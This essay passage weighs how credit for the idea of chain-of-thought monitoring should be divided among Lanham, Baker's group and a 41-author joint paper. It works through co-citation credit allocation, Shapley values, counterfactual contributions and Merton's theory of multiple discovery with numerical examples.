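In *Collective credit allocation in science*, Shen and Barabási (2014) tried to infer whom a field credits for a joint paper from the other works that later papers cite alongside it. If those later papers often cite one author's other work on the subject, the field probably sees the joint paper as mainly that author's.

For example, suppose ten papers cite a joint work by Ann and Ben. Six of the ten also cite a study Ann wrote alone, and two also cite a paper Ben wrote with someone else. These counts are the *co-citation strengths* of the other two works. The joint work has a strength of ten, the number of papers that cite it. Each work's strength is then split equally among its authors.

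| | Joint work | Ann's study | Ben's other paper | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 65% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 35% |
| Co-citation strength | 10 | 6 | 2 | | |

Ann's total is 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 2 = 11, and Ben's is 0.5 × 10 + 0 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. In matrix form, c = As, where A holds the fractions in the first two rows, s the strengths and c the totals.

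Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 Nobel prize-winning papers with more than one author. In 51 of them, the method gave the laureates the largest shares of credit, wherever their names appeared in the author list.

For the 2025 paper, the method would probably favour people who had published other well-known work on chains of thought. Suppose 100 papers cite the joint paper and 60 of those also cite the March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues. If the method considered only these two works, the five people who wrote both would get 6.8% of the credit each, and the joint paper's other 36 authors would get 1.8% each. Zaremba, who worked on both, would get almost four times as much as Korbak, who worked only on the joint paper. Including more works would change these figures, but the method would still measure how prominent people are in the field rather than how much of this paper they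 wrote.

A similar problem arose with a 1985 physics paper that helped win Steven Chu a Nobel prize. Shen and Barabási's method gives his co-author Arthur Ashkin about 40% of the credit and Chu 24%, because later papers often cite Ashkin's earlier work too. If they count only works published after 1985, Chu gets more credit than Ashkin. Anyone using the method on CoT monitoring would also have to decide whether to count earlier work, which is much of what the dispute over credit is about.

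The basic method gives Lanham no credit because she isn't an author of the joint paper. Shen and Barabási also have a version for comparing people who never wrote together, which uses only later papers that cite at least one work by each of them. This version could compare Lanham with Baker, and Lanham's 2023 study of faithfulness would count in her favour. But her 2022 proposal, a forum post, would add nothing unless later papers cited it, and the two databases Shen and Barabási used cover only published papers. She would therefore get credit for testing written reasoning but not for proposing to use it for oversight.

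Shen and Barabási say their method measures perceived contributions, not actual ones, so it will give too little credit to anyone the field has overlooked.

### Dividing the idea's success

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides what a group achieves among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the contributors arrive one at a time, each adds some amount to what the group achieves. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival.

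If v(S) is what a group S would achieve without the others, contributor i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number of people in S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose we score the success of the CoT monitoring idea from 0 to 100, based on how much AI companies do to keep chains of thought readable and monitored. The three contributors are an originator O, who first states the idea; a demonstrator D, who shows that it works; and a joint paper C, which wins support for it. All the numbers are invented.

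- O alone would achieve 10, D alone 20 and C alone 0.
- O and D would achieve 40, O and C 30, and D and C 60.
- All three together achieve 100.

| Order of arrival | O adds | D adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, D, C | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| O, C, D | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| D, O, C | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| D, C, O | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C, O, D | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| C, D, O | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **25** | **45** | **30** |

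The first row shows the actual order of events. Dividing credit by that row alone would give the joint paper 60 and the originator 10, only because the originator came first, when there was nothing else to build on. Averaging over all the orders removes the joint paper's advantage of coming last.

A contributor's *counterfactual contribution* is what would be lost without that contributor. D and C would achieve 60 without O, so O's counterfactual contribution is 100 − 60 = 40. Likewise, D's is 100 − 30 = 70 and C's is 100 − 40 = 60.

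These figures add up to 170, although the total achievement is only 100, because some gains need two contributors and each gets full credit for them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that this is not a paradox. Each figure measures the loss from removing one contributor alone, so nobody should add them up. Removing all three at once would lose 100.

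The two measures are useful for different purposes. Suppose O and D have finished their work, and someone is deciding whether to write the joint paper, which would take effort equivalent to 40 points. The paper would add 60, so it is worth writing. If they compared the effort with C's Shapley value of 30, they would wrongly conclude that it isn't. The Shapley value is better for dividing a prize afterwards, because its shares always add up to the total.

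Counterfactual contributions can also mislead people who are planning separately. If three funders were willing to pay up to 40, 70 and 60 for the three contributions, they might spend 170 to achieve 100. Rohin Shah, now one of the joint paper's senior authors, gave a similar example, which *Shapley values* (2019) discusses. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of good, or fund separate projects that produce 10 each. Because the joint project needs them both, each can claim all 15 units and may prefer it, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. If they compared Shapley values instead, they would choose the separate projects, which give them 10 each rather than 7.5. The forum essay's author replied that a proper counterfactual would also include the option of persuading the other donor to change plans.

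A problem with the Shapley value is that it depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In the example, the joint paper counts as one contributor and gets 30. If its 41 authors are counted separately, and the paper needed all of them to have any effect, their combined share rises to about 59. The originator's share falls from 25 to about 15 and the demonstrator's from 45 to 26, even though the history is the same. Each of the 41 authors would also have a counterfactual contribution of 60.

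The paper probably didn't need all 41 authors. If it would have done just as well with any one of them missing, each would have a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though removing all of them would mean a loss of 60.

### If someone else would soon have had the idea

Lanham's counterfactual contribution depends on whether someone else would have proposed CoT monitoring if she hadn't. If a fourth person, R, would otherwise have stated the same idea just as well, O's counterfactual contribution falls from 40 to zero. If R is also counted as a contributor, the Shapley values are 10 each for O and R, about 47 for D and 33 for C.

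*Shapley values* illustrates the difference between counterfactual contributions and Shapley values with Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who both invented calculus. If either would have invented it without the other, each has a counterfactual contribution of zero but a Shapley value of one half. The Shapley values seem a fairer way to honour them. But Leibniz published his work, while R in the hypothetical example has done nothing, and it seems odd to give R as much credit as O.

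Such cases may be common. Merton studied what he called "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person makes. If he was right, few discoverers make much counterfactual difference except by making the discovery sooner.

However, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned against concluding that all but one of the discoverers are superfluous. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. A discovery that looks inevitable afterwards might have needed all those attempts. A published idea may also go unnoticed until someone states it again, so repetition makes a field more likely to adopt it. Merton noted that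 this had happened to the theory of multiple discovery itself, which people had been rediscovering for centuries.

Both of Merton's points apply to CoT monitoring. Naihin and colleagues built a monitor that read an agent's thoughts 15 months after Lanham's post, apparently without knowing about it, and OpenAI described the idea again in 2024. So someone would probably have proposed it by late 2023 without her, and the delay might have done little harm because reasoning models did not yet exist. But her post influenced Roger's 2023 work and probably the joint paper's terminology, and nobody knows how much later work depended on that influence. Her counterfactual contribution was probably much smaller than her priority suggests, but there is no good reason to put it at zero.

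Merton's second point favours the joint paper. People had published the idea several times, but it had not become a standard concern at AI companies, so restating it in a way those companies noticed was a real contribution.

In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) asked whether credit for a result should depend on other ways of reaching it. In their model, a creator chooses among several routes to the same result, which may rely on different earlier work. They proved that credit can depend only on the route actually taken if the formula for dividing it meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the result's value, and overlapping contributions must not earn extra credit when counted together. The Shapley value meets both conditions.

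Under such a rule, R would get no credit for being able to state an idea that O had already stated. The theorem takes as given what each group contributed to the actual result, so it is consistent with counting R as a contributor from the start, as the calculation above did. Someone has to decide whether to count R before using the formula.

Doron-Arad and Mossel also found that fair credit can create bad incentives. Suppose a researcher can write a paper worth 100 that gets all its value from someone else's earlier work, or a paper worth 1 that is entirely her own. If people who contribute nothing get no credit, she gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so she gains by choosing the less valuable paper. Even in less extreme cases, a researcher may gain by working out an idea again instead of building on an old forum post. There is no evidence that anyone did this with CoT monitoring,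 but dividing credit more precisely would not remove the incentive.

### The case against using numbers

The most serious objection to the Shapley value is that nobody can observe most of the numbers it needs. The example with three contributors uses seven values, and only the value for all three together describes something that happened. The other six are guesses about what one or two of the contributors would have produced without the rest. Treating the 41 authors as separate contributors alongside O and D would require about 8.8 trillion values.

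Changing these guesses can change the results a lot. Someone who thinks OpenAI would have developed CoT monitoring with or without Lanham might raise the value for D and C from 60 to 90. The originator's Shapley value would then fall from 25 to 15, and the counterfactual contribution from 40 to 10. Someone could defend either estimate, and the formulas provide no way to choose between them.

The choice of scale also largely determines the answer. Scoring by what companies do would favour whoever persuaded them, while scoring by how much researchers understood would favour the people who ran the experiments. Neither would give much weight to having said something first. Stating, demonstrating, naming and spreading an idea are different achievements, and there is no natural way to measure them all on one scale.

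The contributors also don't correspond to individual people. Baker led the March study and was a senior author of the joint paper, so he belongs to both D and C. Dividing credit among people would require estimates of what each person did in each work, and the joint paper doesn't provide that information.

Percentages might also change how people behave. Angelakis worries that his penalty could tempt senior authors to move genuine contributors into the acknowledgements. Shen and Barabási expect that some researchers might try to manipulate their shares once they know how the calculation works.

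The best argument for using numbers is that using them reveals people's assumptions. Suppose one person says that Lanham deserves most of the credit and another says that she made no difference. Asking both to estimate what D and C would have achieved without O may show that they disagree about history, or that they agree about it but value different things. Rough estimates are enough for this, and the resulting shares don't need to be published.

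Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that researchers can already acknowledge earlier work by citing it, without giving it a numerical weight. A writer citing work can also describe what someone contributed, for example that Lanham proposed CoT monitoring and that Baker and colleagues tested it on reasoning models. Readers couldn't learn this from shares of 25 and 45.
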